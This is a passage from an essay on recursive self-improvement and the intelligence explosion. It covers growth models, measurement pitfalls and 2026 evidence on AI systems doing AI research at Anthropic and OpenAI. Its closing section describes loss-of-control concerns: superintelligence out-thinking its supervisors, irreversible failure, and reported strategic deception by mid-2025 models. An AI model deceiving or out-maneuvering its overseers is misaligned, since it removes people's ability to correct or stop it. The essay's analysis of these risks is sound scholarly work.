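Research also needs computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the rule still holds if researchers can manage with fewer experiments, for instance by choosing them better. If they can't, extra researchers just wait for results. The exponent shrinks to 1 − β, and growth runs away only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. But in that case human researchers alone would already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible. Whether growth runs away therefore depends largely on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this, from data on four AI companies,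 lead to opposite conclusions.

The rule also treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He replaces the rule with a model in which research consists of many tasks. AI progress increases both the share of tasks AI can do, which he calls capability, and the amount of work it does per unit of computing power, which he calls efficiency.

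In Tadepalli's model, growth runs away only if AI becomes both more capable and cheaper fast enough, and the slower of the two improvements sets the pace. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes ten times as fast, however cheap the AI becomes. For research to go a hundred times as fast, AI has to take over nine-tenths of the remaining work. Greater capability alone is not enough either, because a fixed amount of computing power gets spread thinly over more and more tasks.

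Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions the idea that λ is a constant. If it is, progress can go as fast as anyone likes provided that enough researchers work at once. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, imagines a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, its productivity will not have doubled ten minutes later, because people have to find improvements, carry them out and test them, one round after another. How many researchers can usefully work at once depends on the tools for dividing up and recombining their work, and those tools have to improve too. He distinguishes three cases:

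1. If the tools improve at least as quickly as the supply of research effort grows, the usual result holds.
2. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later.
3. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and it stops climbing.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably bring a technological explosion. But he says the usual forecasts of its timing are incomplete because hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve.

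Cunningham and colleagues give another reason an acceleration might start and then stop, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost by only about half. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

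These bottlenecks all depend on the supply of computing power staying fixed. Over a longer period, better AI raises income, which pays for more chips and more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this economic loop and the links between fields of research. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough.

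### Improvement in rounds

All of these equations treat progress as continuous. Ord argues that self-improvement instead comes in rounds, because an AI system has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute. He shows that the length of a round, called the generation time, determines whether the curve can reach infinity.

Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular if it reaches infinity at a finite date. Under the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and growing continuously, A reaches infinity after one year. If A instead grows by A² once a year, when the new system is ready, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the first five years. This growth is super-exponential but not singular, because only finitely many rounds happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. No rule for the size of the improvements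 can make growth singular while the rounds have a fixed length.

Super-exponential growth without an asymptote is possible in continuous models too, but only in a narrow range, for example when the speed is proportional to A × log A. Kurzweil preferred that equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. When improvement comes in rounds, this kind of growth becomes the normal case. Singular growth then requires rounds that keep getting shorter, and Ord's theorem states how quickly. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions both hold:

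- The Zeno condition: the generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
- The boundlessness condition: the improvements add up to more than any limit.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so capability is finite on every date. If the improvements have a finite total, capability never gets past a certain level. If the generation times have a finite total and the improvements do not, capability passes any given level after finitely many rounds, and all the rounds finish before a fixed date, so capability passes every level before then.

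Self-improvement runs away only if all its generations together take a finite time. Generation times can shrink towards zero without meeting this condition. If they are 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the third and fourth add up to more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on, so the total passes any limit. If they are 1 year, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total stays below 1.65 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same boundary around 1999. According to Ord, he worked out that the computer-speed version of the explosion reaches infinity if machine speed rises with the square of the number of generations, but not if it rises in proportion to that number, so exponential growth isn't needed.

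Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, and Ord's two examples show how strange the results can be.

| | Growth without a singularity | Growth with a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Length of round n, in years | 1/n | 1/n^1.01 |
| What each round does to A | Multiplies it by 2^A | Adds 1/n |
| A after four rounds (about 25 months), starting from 1 | A number with 620 digits | About 3.1 |
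| Date of infinity | Never | After about 100 years |

The process on the left would be the most violent change in history, even though its curve has no singularity. People living through the process on the right would notice very little for decades.

### Solomonoff's example with a floor

Solomonoff's 1985 paper contains the earliest worked model of this kind. He assumed that the computer science community, made up of people and machines, grows at a speed equal to spending on AI hardware times computing power per dollar. He also assumed that computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the community's size. The community's growth speed then depends on the square of its size, much like in Bostrom's second case, so the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive rate of spending. Cutting spending to a hundredth of its starting level moves that date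 only from about 4.6 years to 21.5 years.

Solomonoff didn't believe the infinity his equations predicted. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and that his depended on new technologies continuing to cut the cost of computing. In his main scenario, the equations reached infinity about 11 years after machines matched the computer science community, and he thought growth of at least a hundredfold by then was very likely. To illustrate this, he listed a century of advances, from relativity and the car to the laser, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in one year.

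He assumed that computing costs halve every four years under human researchers alone. Later writers usually start from two years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the doublings in their version take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The next would take three weeks without that limit, so it and every later doubling take a month.

| Time from the start | With self-improvement | At the original pace |
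|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 46.5 months | 32-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 58.5 months | about 131,000-fold | 5.4-fold |

After month 46.5 growth is exponential, and Ord's theorem rules out an asymptote. But in the year after the rounds stop getting shorter, capability grows 4,096-fold, which would have taken 24 years at the original pace. A proof that growth can't be singular is therefore little comfort. Ord adds that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress, leaving much less time to respond to what goes wrong.

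It seems very likely that there is a minimum time each round of self-improvement can take. The feedback loops Ord lists range from decades (designing a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips) to seconds (an AI system rewriting the software around itself). The fast loops change only a small part of what makes a system better, so they probably run out of improvements soon unless the slow loops advance too.

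Training is the loop forecasters have studied most. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumed that, without retraining, AI software would have to double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubled. In the research model, that corresponds to λ exceeding β by 0.2. Retraining raises the number to about six, because developers have to use one doubling of training efficiency to halve the training run's length instead of making the model smarter. On this analysis, an explosion takes only about 20% longer.

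Retraining causes a much longer delay if training runs are not already short. In a spreadsheet model that begins with a 100-day run, software reaches infinity after about 16 months with retraining and about five without it. Both calculations assume that training runs can shrink without limit and that developers can always split training across enough chips. The Zeno condition fails without the second assumption.

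### Ceilings and phases

Growth could also stop because capability itself reaches a ceiling. In the simplest equation for this, a second term slows exponential growth down:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is small compared with K, the second term hardly matters. If K is 1,000, growth at A = 1 is 99.9% as fast as the pure exponential. Growth is half as fast at A = 500 and stops at A = 1,000. The curve is shaped like a stretched S, and no one could tell from early measurements where it will flatten. Ord gives several reasons to expect a ceiling for machine intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would need to run experiments, could lose a sufficiently unbalanced game and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. A civilization that stays near one star has a limited supply of energy for thinking. Some AI designs may also run into their own difficulties long before any of these limits applies.

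Thorstad warns against assuming that steep growth will continue, using the example of world population. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to past data predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth has slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

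Ord agrees that hyperbolic models eventually fail but doesn't think this makes them useless. A hyperbola that fits only briefly may still fit across a very large range of capability if the ceiling is high enough. This is a fair answer, but it depends on how high the ceiling is. Population grew only two-and-a-half-fold between 1900 and 1975, whereas an intelligence explosion would matter because it covered a much larger range. The early part of the curve isn't enough to determine the height of the ceiling.

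Putting the floor and the ceiling together, Ord describes an explosion in phases, starting from a baseline:

0. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs. Only this phase is super-exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its floor. Capability still grows exponentially, but at a machine's pace.
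3. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

In the worked example, phase 1 ends after 46.5 months, at a 32-fold gain. If the ceiling were a million-fold gain, capability would come close to it about 15 months later at the phase 2 pace. Most of the growth would happen after the acceleration had ended. Ord finds this pattern quite plausible, provided each round keeps improving capability by a constant percentage.

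### How the choice of measure matters

This all assumes that A can be measured, but the shape of its curve depends on the choice of scale, as does the proportionality thesis. Suppose we measure a chess program's strength by its odds against a fixed opponent, and those odds rise tenfold in one year, a hundredfold in the next and a thousandfold in the one after, which is super-exponential growth. On the Elo scale, where a tenfold rise in the odds is worth 400 points, the program gains 400, then 800, then 1,200 points. Its total gain triples from 400 to 1,200 and then only doubles to 2,400, so Elo ratings can conceal super-exponential growth.

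A singularity in strength would also show up in Elo ratings. Elo is the logarithm of strength, and a quantity goes to infinity by some date if and only if its logarithm does. Ord concludes that a forecaster looking for singular growth can use either scale.

The choice does matter when one measure can go to infinity and the other can't. Imagine a machine that makes 10 errors per 100 hours of work, and suppose that its makers eliminate two of them every year. The average time between errors, which engineers often use as a measure of reliability, rises as follows:

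| Year | Errors per 100 hours | Hours between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The right-hand column is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote at year 5, but the machine has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of work. Similarly, the first mathematical description of a black hole contained infinities at its edge and its centre, and physicists took decades to establish that only the one at the edge came from the choice of coordinates.

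This bears on one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Ord points out that a time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between errors. An infinite horizon would show that the system could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability at any length. The system might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might do much harder tasks with far less computing power. METR also says that the current version of the test can't estimate horizons beyond 16 hours of human work, because it has no longer tasks.

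A measure of computing efficiency could mislead in a similar way, because it could go to infinity while performance levelled off on tasks that nobody can check cleanly.

Even with a good measure, nobody can tell from a stretch of data whether growth is singular, because both of Ord's conditions concern what happens over infinitely many rounds. Suppose a measure of capability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on. This pattern has no asymptote, although the power-law model would suggest one and capability grows about 310-fold in the first year.

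Small measurement errors make this even harder. If the first doubling takes a year, the research model reaches infinity after about 73 years when λ exceeds β by 0.02, but never does when λ is 0.02 below β. This difference in λ is far too small for today's estimates to detect. Yet the two versions reach a thousandfold gain after about 9.4 and 10.7 years respectively.

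## Evidence on whether AI research is speeding itself up

The research model produces runaway growth only if λ exceeds β, meaning that the extra researchers each improvement supplies outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. Economists have tracked for decades how much progress a given amount of research produces, which gives some idea of β. Evidence on the whole loop is newer and covers less than a year. It comes from AI laboratories, which in 2026 published estimates of how much of their own research is done by AI systems.

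### Five grounds for doubt

Thorstad grouped the historical arguments against an intelligence explosion under five headings. He accepted that machines may come close to human general intelligence, and disputed only how fast and for how long they would improve after that.

Thorstad starts by placing the burden of proof on advocates of an intelligence explosion, and thinks the idea deserves very little credence until they offer many excellent reasons for it. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years, and with a doubling every two years it would still take 20. Advocates usually assume faster growth than either. In the discussion under Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper, a commenter replied that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run, so it isn't extraordinary to expect the pattern to continue. Thorstad answered a similar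 comment under Harris's *Summary against the singularity hypothesis* by saying that the fastest sustained growth ever observed is exponential, and that history shows moves from slower to faster phases. These descriptions are compatible, since a series of ever faster phases looks like a hyperbola over a long enough period. Another commenter there asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would convince him. A reasonable answer would be an acceleration in AI research caused by AI itself, which researchers can now look for.

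Good ideas also get harder to find. The research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, which amounts to an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort. In medicine, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields dropped by 15%, so a dollar bought roughly half as much growth as before. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because the easy discoveries run out whether humans or AI systems do the research.

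The figures for chips are less discouraging when put into the research model. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so an eighteen-fold fall in productivity is about 13% per doubling, which makes β about 0.2. If AI had the same β, its growth would run away as long as doubling the number of AI researchers made research more than 15% faster. Drug research also lacks the relevant feedback, since a new drug doesn't help find more drugs. As a commenter under Kruus's summary pointed out, research effort can grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad accepts this, and says he counts diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a decisive obstacle. Still, β could be much higher for AI than for chips.

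Thorstad takes his argument about bottlenecks from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. It uses the same arithmetic as Tadepalli's model, in which speeding up nine-tenths of the work makes the whole at most ten times as fast. If that nine-tenths is done ten times as fast, the whole is 5.3 times as fast. Self-improvement also depends on mines, power supplies and factories, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

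A commenter under Harris's summary replied that the inputs to AI progress can substitute for one another. Developers who are short of data can write algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. The share of work that machines can't speed up may also shrink. Thorstad's arithmetic is right for any fixed share, so the dispute is about how quickly AI reduces that share.

His next argument is about physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Limits like these must slow growth eventually, but progress also comes from better algorithms, and AI already finds some of them. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovered algorithms that cut the training time of large language models by 1%. Algorithms could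 still improve after Moore's law ends, though the experiments needed to find better ones might become harder to afford.

Thorstad's last piece of evidence is the survey that found only linear gains from exponential growth in computing power, in fields from chess to weather prediction. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, had published similar evidence that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although computers and algorithms both improved exponentially. CITP's next post, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), reported that some readers saw linear gains in Elo as exponential gains in quality. Ord's observation that Elo is logarithmic supports this view. A player 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, which is odds of 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8.

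This reply works for chess but not for every example on the list. In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting data grow so quickly that each extra day of accurate forecast takes several times more computing power, and the extra day is what people want. For self-improvement, what matters is how much a better AI system speeds up the next round of research, which has to be measured in the research itself because it can't be found by rescaling a test score.

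### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu showed that runaway growth depends largely on whether extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The table uses their formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, to show how much research gets done, relative to the start, if the number of researchers rises and computing power doesn't.

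| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what companies chose to buy. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to computing power, a company with a σ of 2.58 will raise its computing power per researcher by about 28%, while a company with a σ of zero will not change it. They gathered 27 yearly observations of wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and the computing power used for training at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. This gives the estimate of 2.58, at which a software-only explosion is at least possible.

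Their other estimate replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its best models. Those models keep growing, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The resulting σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

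Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates deserves much weight. The weak point of the estimate near zero is its figure for research computing power. They had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run constant. The calculation also holds training computing power fixed, so only the number of staff can vary with prices. The estimate therefore means only that, for a given amount of training, headcounts hardly followed prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The other estimate rests on better data, but it collapsed when they added training computing power to the equation, which should have left it unchanged.

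More recent evidence addresses related questions. In a July note, METR (2026) examined what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic implied about the speed of its researchers. The rise is consistent with two cases. If code and other research work depend heavily on each other, researchers use the time they save on coding for the other work. AI must then have made coding at least 23 times as fast, and researchers as a whole work about 2.75 times as fast. If code can replace nearly everything else, researchers spend almost all their time coding and produce only 4.2 times as much code per hour.

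OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports what the company's research staff said they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its people. This suggests that the staff considered losing 30% of their computing power about as bad as losing 40% of their colleagues. The comparison is some evidence about the effects of small changes, but not about those of a thousandfold increase in researchers.

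### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimates that its own model, Claude, led, rather than only helped with, under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) adds that Claude takes part in more than 90% of the work in some way. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

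If the 26% is a share of the time research used to take, and that part now takes no time while the rest goes at its old pace, then by Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic research is 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But OpenAI also measures its agents' success on individual tasks, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

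The November report counted tasks that agents completed on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Results varied widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

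| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These rates can't be turned into a speed-up because they don't show how much time each kind of work takes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the rise since March. A bottleneck would form among the tasks at the bottom of the table. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the main constraint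 on progress, though it says computing power may matter more as other constraints ease.

OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas in its recent models had come from. Those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas in both models. These are a few people's recollections, but they matter because human researchers believe they still have an advantage in choosing and shaping ideas. One interviewee had no confidence that this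 advantage would last long.

### Whether progress itself is faster

Agents could finish many tasks without models improving any sooner. The best evidence on the pace of improvement comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing staff and seeing data on training and unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale.

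METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and thought the true speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. AI would then account for about 70 points of the extra 90% in speed, more than the 35% that Claude-led work could explain on its own. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant and not through fully autonomous contributions.

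The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of giving calibrated answers to such questions.

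There are also good reasons to be cautious about the 1.9 figure. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying they kept competitors from learning how to speed up. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

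OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, though the two baselines differ. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier acceleration to 2024, when companies first released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agents did little AI research then, so that acceleration must have come mostly from people finding a better method. A single acceleration can therefore happen without AI speeding up AI research. METR attributes the latest one to AI, but its evidence isn't public.

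The 2026 measurements show that AI does a large and growing share of AI research, and they make it likely that progress at one leading company has become faster as a result. They don't show that returns will hold up over many generations. Runaway growth requires each generation of systems to raise the pace of research again without extra computing power or people, and nobody held those constant in 2026. For example, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than ever, but its computing power had also grown significantly. The share of research that AI leads is weak evidence on this too. It can't pass 100%, so its steep rise must end, and only then would λ and β alone determine what happens. Until then, Trammell's case in which automation raises the growth rate permanently but only once looks the same as the beginning of an explosion.

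Better evidence may come soon, because rounds of model development are getting short. Three of Anthropic's internal models finished training between July and October, though models that close together probably shared much of their development. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion. Its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

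### Forecasts

METR's finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, which would not need people, is now less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

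He estimates that the speed-up came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which recursive self-improvement leads to superintelligence in 2027. He writes that METR's report led many people to shorten their timelines, but that his own views changed only slightly because he had already revised them. He thinks the early date could still change, because people could stop the laboratories or the laboratories could choose to stop. OpenAI has a later target of March 2028 for a related milestone, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

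Mowshowitz's extrapolation starts from METR's estimate for a single company, so it doesn't independently confirm the speed-up. It would also be weaker if that estimate proved too high. His date and OpenAI's target both concern when AI will take over research, not how quickly capability would grow afterwards. In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers that Thorstad cites, the median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following human-level AI within two years. The 2026 measurements have improved the evidence on AI taking over research much more than the evidence on what would follow.

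### What has overtaken the sceptics

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi wrote that nobody had observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement, that people had conceived every major architectural advance since 2023, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. The last claim has held up least well. Epoch AI and METR both report accelerations, and the earlier one had already begun when he wrote. His graph could not have shown an acceleration anyway, because he calculated its line for observed progress from the growth of computing power and a standard formula relating computing power to error, which leaves out improvements in algorithms.

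El Louadi also compared research spending with results. Spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models neared that limit, whatever the state of research. His claim that people supplied the big ideas was sound when he made it. The accounts of Codex's part in GPT-6.2 Astra are the first small sign of a change.

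*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models try to improve themselves. Most attempts stall after a few rounds. Models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback, and the more successful systems depend on tests that people designed. These results apply to closed loops, in which a model mostly judges itself. A laboratory checks each idea by running experiments and testing the resulting model, so its progress need not stall for the same reason. But people still choose most of the tests, and the review concludes that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

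In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI has made extraordinary advances in mathematics and that some systems improve parts of their own machinery. But he argues that improving components under human direction is radically different from a process that keeps itself going on nothing but computing resources, power and data. He compares these partial improvements to research on the origin of life, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but can't get them to sustain one another. He also doubts that optimising towards goals people have set could produce a new framework on the scale of calculus or quantum mechanics, and he expects the major new ideas in AI to come from people for the foreseeable future.

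His forecast about ideas already looks less secure after the reports on GPT-6.2 Astra, though none of the ideas in those reports was on the scale of calculus. The distinction between improving parts of the process and sustaining all of it is sound, and none of the 2026 figures shows AI doing the latter, since people directed the research in every case. An intelligence explosion might not need as much independence as Klainerman asks for, because the loop could still run very fast if people did a tenth of the work and their share kept shrinking. The direct test would be to give an AI system a laboratory's computing power and see whether it can build a better successor, and whether that successor can do the same. Conitzer's experiment tried only the first step, with an ordinary customer's resources, and fell short.

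## What would set superintelligence apart from earlier technologies

People have usually learned to control a technology after it existed. Steam boilers killed many people before governments required inspections, and cars were on the roads for decades before they had seat belts. Even if self-improvement leads to superintelligence, anyone who wants controls ready in advance has to explain why learning to control it afterward would fail.

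Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that superintelligence would be "radically different" from a tool that adds a little to human abilities, and listed eight unusual things about it. One of them, a sudden arrival, describes the route to superintelligence and not the thing itself. The others, together with his later remarks on how well such a system would plan and how hard it would be to stop, come down to six features:

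1. Self-improvement: it can design better versions of itself, or better successors, which can then do the same.
2. Invention: it can develop new technologies in practically every field.
3. Goals: it has aims and acts to achieve them.
4. Out-thinking its supervisors: it is better than they are at the reasoning their supervision depends on.
5. Copying and speed: it can run as many copies as the hardware allows, and each can think and act much faster than a person.
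6. Irreversible failure: if it goes wrong, people may be unable to stop it or repair the damage.

### What each feature requires

Bostrom expected self-improvement to come from better hardware and from changes the system makes to its own code. Ord uses the term more broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, and in that sense self-improvement began some time ago. His examples include a 2016 method in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks, and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices. A system that could keep the process going without people would be new, and the AI systems of 2026 cannot do that.

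Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make, meaning that it would do the inventing from then on. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology people can now foresee, including a cure for ageing and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely.

To be a "last invention", a superintelligence would have to do the thinking of a whole society, so being cleverer than any one person would not be enough. It would have to be enormously more intelligent than a person or run in very many copies. Katja Grace's essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he draws on what countless other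 people discovered and built. Grace infers that a machine twice as smart as any person would not get to use technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. AI systems already produce new mathematics and new algorithms, which is a small part of what a last invention would do.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher List (2021) argues that to pursue goals, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on its beliefs to get what it wants. His example is a person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there. Animals, robots and companies can all meet these conditions, but List still thinks that AI systems making high-stakes decisions in uncontrolled surroundings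 may be the first artefacts that are genuine decision-makers.

A superintelligence does not, by definition, have to have goals. Bostrom thought that one confined to a narrow set of problems might remain a tool, while a general one would be able to make its own plans. In his view, great intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and a superintelligence's aims need not be like human ones. It might want only to serve humanity, or only to make as many paperclips as possible.

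The AI agents of 2026 carry out long, multi-step tasks, so they arguably meet List's conditions while they are working. It is much less clear whether they have goals of their own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for agency "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of how probable agency is. None of the 19 studies gave strong reason to think its findings would carry over to real use.

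The worry that machines could out-think people goes back at least to Turing. In a 1951 passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they do. He supposed they might keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", which would work only if someone could recognise those moments.

A machine out-thinks its supervisors when it is better than they are at skills such as judging whether a piece of work is sound or predicting how the other side will react. Doing its task better than they could is not enough. For example, a chess program beats the person who runs it, but that person needs no skill at chess to switch it off. In the mid-2025 systems, Uuk and colleagues found some evidence of strategic deception, including several independent demonstrations, though the models may only have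 been following patterns in artificial prompts. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. A more recent Anthropic experiment, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score on this kind of judgement, which people who supervise AI research also need, rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

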